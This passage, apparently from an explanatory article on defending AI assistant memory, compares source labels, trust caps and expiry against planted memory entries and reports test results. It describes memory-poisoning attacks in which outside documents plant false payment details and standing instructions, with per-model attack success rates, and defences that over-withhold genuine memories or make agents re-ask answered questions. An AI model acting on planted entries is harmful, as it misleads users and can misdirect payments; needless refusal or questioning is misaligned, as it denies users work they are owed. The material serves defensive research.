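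Exponential decay would reduce an entry's weight to 0.1 after 2.3 times its stability, but here unvetted entries had that weight from the moment they were written. This effectively bans them, because similarity scores run from 0 to 1, so an unvetted entry can score at most 0.1, which almost any vetted entry would beat. Genuine entries that nobody had vetted would also disappear from the results, an effect this test didn't measure.

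### What the protection costs ordinary users

Capping trust by channel has a similar drawback in Nous. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy averaged 54 percent with the cap, compared with 100 percent without it. Capped accuracy was 88 percent where conflicts were sparse and 21 percent where false reports were common. The cap applies equally to true and planted corrections, and when there are only two possible values, a report rated 0.3 counts as evidence against the value it gives.

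*The Price of Safety* tested whether four defences had such drawbacks in ordinary conversations with no attacker. It ran 255 LoCoMo questions three times under each condition and found no detectable loss of accuracy from any defence. The uncertainty was between 2.4 and 4.6 points either way, so the test could have missed a small loss. Running all four defences together increased token use by at most 4.5 percent.

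One defence was designed to block text that didn't come from the user, and it caused no measured loss in performance on LoCoMo. This result means little, because LoCoMo doesn't record where text came from and the program treated all of it as the user's, so the defence had nothing to block.

Another defence had a model judge whether each retrieved memory looked trustworthy, without seeing the question or the original conversation. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9 percent of questions. In an audit of 50 withheld memories, 48 contained nothing to justify withholding them, and 26 were relevant to the question. Withholding those 26 turned a right answer into a wrong one in only three cases, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

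The best measurement of what source labels cost comes from Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, who ran six current models as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions. Outside documents contained false payment details, false contacts and harmful standing instructions, 150 planted items per model. In one condition the model saw a label with each entry's source. In another the program also enforced the labels, so an entry from outside could lead to a payment or a message only after the user had confirmed it. The last three columns come from separate runs without an attacker and show how many requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user. All figures are percentages:

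| Model | Attack success: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Completed alone: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 86 |
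| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models but had little effect on Llama. Llama's remaining 5 percent under enforcement came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. The figure was 15 percent with a user who approved half of them.

All six models ended at 86 percent because of how Motwani built the test. Each run had 15 true facts from outside, and each required one exchange with the user the first time the agent needed it, for a total of 15 exchanges in 105 requests. The program then stored the confirmed value as the user's own. The number of exchanges a real assistant needs would depend on how many outside facts it relies on and on whether the user knows the right answer, as the simulated user always did.

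The more careful models asked extra questions when labels were shown but not enforced, because that version also merged entries on the same subject. The user's answer became part of an untrusted entry, so the model later asked for it again. More than half of Gemini's questions (80 of 155) were about something the user had already told it.

The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better, particularly against labels that the program only shows.

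### Age and source compared

Applied to four entries in Lena's assistant, the two signals would have these effects:

| Entry | Fading by age | Enforced source label |
|---|---|---|
| Her old employer, which she stated herself | Weakens it, unless the agent keeps looking it up | Leaves it fully trusted |
| A false employer, planted yesterday through a web page | Leaves it near full weight | Stops it from triggering an action |
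| Her allergy, which she mentioned once two years ago | Loses it | Keeps it |
| A supplier's correct new bank account, sent by email | Leaves it near full weight for now | Requires one confirmation |

Source labels don't help with the first entry, because Lena was a trustworthy source when she said it. They can also slow a correction. If Nous assigns Brandt a probability of 99.9 percent and Lena's statements a reliability of 0.9, she has to mention her new firm four times before the answer changes. Nous detected every genuine change in Singh's scenarios, so this delay may matter only for facts she has confirmed many times. Age is at least relevant to outdated facts, although a newer statement from the same person is better evidence.

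For planted entries, a record of the source differs from age mainly in what an outsider can change. An attacker can keep a planted entry fresh by choosing its timing or subject, or by repeating it. Hu and Ramachandran found that a false date in the text can also mislead the model. If the program labels an entry by the channel it came through, the label doesn't depend on wording, timing or repetition, so the attacker has to get the text into a trusted channel or persuade the user to repeat it.

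Motwani's tests allow a rough comparison of source labels and expiry. One version had no source labels and only made text copied directly from tools expire. It did no better than no defence for any model, because the agent's own notes about that text remained. In the version with visible labels, entries from outside expired after 20 sessions. Attack success fell from 93 to 67 percent, even though Llama acted on outside entries in 347 of 349 cases when it had nothing more trustworthy. Expiry probably explains part of that drop. The rest would come from cases where the user had stated the right value, since Llama always chose the trusted entry when it had both kinds and used one. Expiry therefore accounts for at most 26 points, and enforcing the labels removed another 62.

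Expiry also deleted true facts from outside sources. With enforced labels, the needed detail was missing in between 1 and 4 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet, Gemini and Llama, compared with none when these models had no defence.

Source labels also make it possible to remove planted items after an attack. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. With labels, this removed all the planted items the agent had stored. Without them, 67 to 93 percent remained, because the agent's notes didn't record which document they came from. Motwani didn't count the true entries lost along with the planted ones. There may have been some, because the program labelled everything the agent noted after reading a document in a session as coming from that document.
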